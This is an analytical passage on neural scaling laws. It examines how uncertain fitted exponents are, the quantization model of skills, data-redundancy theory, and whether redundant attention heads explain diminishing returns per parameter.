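A fitted curve may be less certain than a standard error of 0.02 suggests. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) re-examined four sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs. They fitted the usual formula to each set by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the observed losses at least as well. At up to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the two most extreme curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in how much compute a given loss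 would require.

Some of this disagreement comes from imperfect fitting. The standard method left an error between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But better fitting does not always remove the disagreement. On one artificial dataset, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. Different sets of constants can produce similar curves over the observed range but different curves outside it. An exponent close to one third is therefore compatible with the theory, but it could also be compatible with many others.

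The exponent also depends on the formula. Videau and colleagues add one constant, *k*, that lets model size and data interact:

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + L0

With plentiful data, the loss above L0 falls as N^(−ak), so the exponent to compare with one third is *ak*, not *a*. On the researchers' training runs, this change to the formula cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models that were larger than any in the fit and trained on more data. They also estimated the slope directly, without choosing a formula. A slope that shrinks as N^(−1.3) corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3, which supports a value near one third better than any single fit does.

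### Diminishing returns from data

More training text also brings diminishing returns, even when the model keeps the same heads and layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports a data exponent of 0.30, so halving the data term takes about ten times as much text (2^(1/0.30)). It takes 6.7 times as much with Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of 0.3658, and 11 times with the original value of 0.2849.

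Longer training may make heads more or less redundant, but it adds no components. An account based on added components can therefore explain at most the size term. For a model like Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a size term of 0.081 and a data term of 0.075, so the account would leave nearly half of the loss that could still be removed unexplained.

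### Rarer skills

Returns can diminish even if every added parameter does something new. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills and facts, which they call quanta (the name is unrelated to storing weights in fewer bits). In their model, a network learns the most frequently used quanta first. Each one takes up the same number of parameters and lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that require it.

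Suppose that the share of tokens requiring the *k*-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). A model with N parameters has room for n = N/C quanta, and its remaining loss comes from the quanta it has not learned:

L − L0 ∝ Σ 1/k^(α+1), summed over all k above n

This sum is approximately proportional to n^(−α), so the loss above L0 falls as N^(−α). With α = 0.3478, a quantum ten times further down the list is useful 10^1.3478, or about 22, times less often. The scaling formula's gain per added parameter fell by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size. In the quantization model, that decline comes entirely from later quanta being rarer, not from redundancy.

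Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task made of 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even, and some subtasks appeared much more often than others. Networks with a single hidden layer learned each subtask fairly suddenly once the network or dataset reached a certain size. Larger networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The loss averaged over all subtasks fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

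The evidence from language models is less direct. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. Some tokens became predictable abruptly at one size, but most improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if predicting most tokens requires several quanta, but gradual learning without separate quanta would produce a similar pattern.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in the smallest Pythia model. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose losses would change its parameters in similar ways. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The theory predicts that group size should fall with rank as a power law. They expected a slope of −1.08 and measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

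The expected slope is itself doubtful because it comes from an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia's loss. That loss appears to include the irreducible part, L0, whereas the theory concerns only the loss above L0. Including L0 can greatly lower the fitted exponent. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and 300 billion training tokens, total loss falls from 3.34 at 20 million parameters to 2.23 at 2 billion. A power law through those two totals has an exponent of 0.088, even though the size term has an exponent of 0.348. Using 0.348 would make the expected slope about −1.35. The measured slope of −1.24 is compatible with either value, so it provides little support for the theory's link between skill frequencies and the scaling exponent.

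The quantization model makes a sharper prediction about data. If a model must see a certain number of examples of each quantum to learn it, the data exponent should be α/(α + 1), where α is the parameter exponent, so it should always be smaller than α. The original parameter exponent of 0.339 gives a prediction of 0.253, fairly close to the original data exponent of 0.285. The re-estimated parameter exponent of 0.348 gives 0.258, far below the re-estimated data exponent of 0.366. The theory looks wrong under the re-estimated fit, which describes the training runs better.

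*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness when training steps replace data. The quantization model usually predicts slower improvement than researchers observe. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, in which networks learn skills one after another, gives equal exponents for parameters and training steps. Neither model includes the possibility that larger networks learn more from each example, an omission that Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation of the quantization model.

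### Redundancy in the data

Bi and Calhoun's *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (2025) also explains diminishing returns by redundancy, but in the data rather than among a model's components. It studies kernel ridge regression, which predicts the value for a new input from its similarity to the training examples and uses a penalty of strength λ to avoid fitting noise.

The prediction error has two parts. A strong penalty makes the method miss detail, which adds an error proportional to λ^(2s), where *s* is larger for smoother targets. A weak penalty lets in noise, which adds an error proportional to λ^(−1/β)/n, where *n* is the number of examples. The constant β describes how quickly the variance of the data falls from one main direction to the next. The total error is smallest when the two parts are of similar size, and it then falls as n^(−α), where

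α = 2s/(2s + 1/β)

With s = 0.5 and β = 2, the exponent is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. Bi and Calhoun call 1/β the redundancy of the data, so higher redundancy means slower improvement:

| β | Directions with at least a thousandth of the largest variance | Exponent when s = 0.5 | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 316 | 0.55 | 3.6 times as much |
| 2 | 31 | 0.67 | 2.8 times as much |
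| 5 | 3 | 0.83 | 2.3 times as much |

In the second column, the variance of the *i*-th direction is assumed to be proportional to i^(−β). The paper prints i^(−1/β), but that contradicts its formula and its statement that a larger β means a steeper decline.

The table also shows that redundancy here means something very different from redundancy in heads. Bi and Calhoun call data highly redundant when many directions have substantial variance, because the method then has more to estimate. The rank measures applied to feed-forward blocks would count these directions as independent. Despite its title, the paper therefore does not support the claim that redundant heads cause diminishing returns.

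Reducing this kind of redundancy would not end diminishing returns either. The exponent approaches 1 as β grows, and even at 1, halving the error takes twice as much data. The formula can also match any exponent between 0 and 1, and different values can produce the same one. A data exponent of 0.30 fits β = 2 with *s* at about 0.11, or β = 5 with *s* at about 0.04. Predicting an exponent for language models would therefore require measuring *s* and β separately. Bi and Calhoun confirmed the formula on artificial data but say they have not tested it on real datasets.

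### How redundancy could become an explanation

Chen and colleagues' claim would be easier to test if it predicted a scaling exponent. Combining it with the quantization model can yield one, if we assume that the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of separate roles. In Qwen2.5, the number of roles grew roughly as the number of heads to the power 0.80, so under this assumption growing redundancy would multiply the scaling exponent by 0.80. A family with an exponent of 0.34 would have had one of about 0.42 if every head had filled its own role.

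Under these assumptions, halving the size term takes 7.7 times as many parameters with the redundancy and 5.2 times as many without it. The difference is considerable, but returns diminish in both cases. The estimated effect of redundancy is also probably too large, because part of the decline in roles per head comes from the way the rank score depends on the number of heads.

Chen and colleagues propose training heads to be more independent at a fixed model size. Their experiment could also help test whether redundancy causes diminishing returns, but it would have to be run at several sizes, and the benefit would have to grow with model size. If the training method cut the size term by 10% in every model, each tenfold increase in parameters would still multiply that term by 0.45, and returns would diminish as before.

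Such an effect should be measurable in fairly small models. If the exponent rose from 0.35 to 0.42, the size term after a hundredfold increase in parameters would be 28% lower than with the original exponent. For models growing from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss would differ by about 0.1, much more than it usually varies between training runs. Researchers would also need to confirm with Matched-2 that heads had become harder to replace, because the training method could change the loss for some other reason.

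### Loss per parameter and progress at the frontier

The best available models can keep improving at the same rate each year even if returns per parameter diminish. Epoch AI (September 2026) estimates that the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Over that period, developers also changed their training data, their training methods and how much computation models use when answering. The index reflects the combined effect of these changes, while the size term describes only the effect of changing the number of parameters.

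The index can also rise steadily while the loss falls by less each year. If developers tripled the number of parameters every year and changed nothing else, the size term would shrink by about 32% a year, so each year's drop in loss would be about two-thirds of the previous one. But a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed drop in loss, and benchmarks give some skills far more weight than ordinary text does. Suppose one token in ten million requires a certain skill, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 5. The average loss would fall by only 0.0000005, but every question on a specialised exam could depend on that skill.

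Progress on the index therefore can't show whether heads in newer models have become more or less redundant. Measuring CFS requires a model's weights, which outside researchers have only when the developer releases them.
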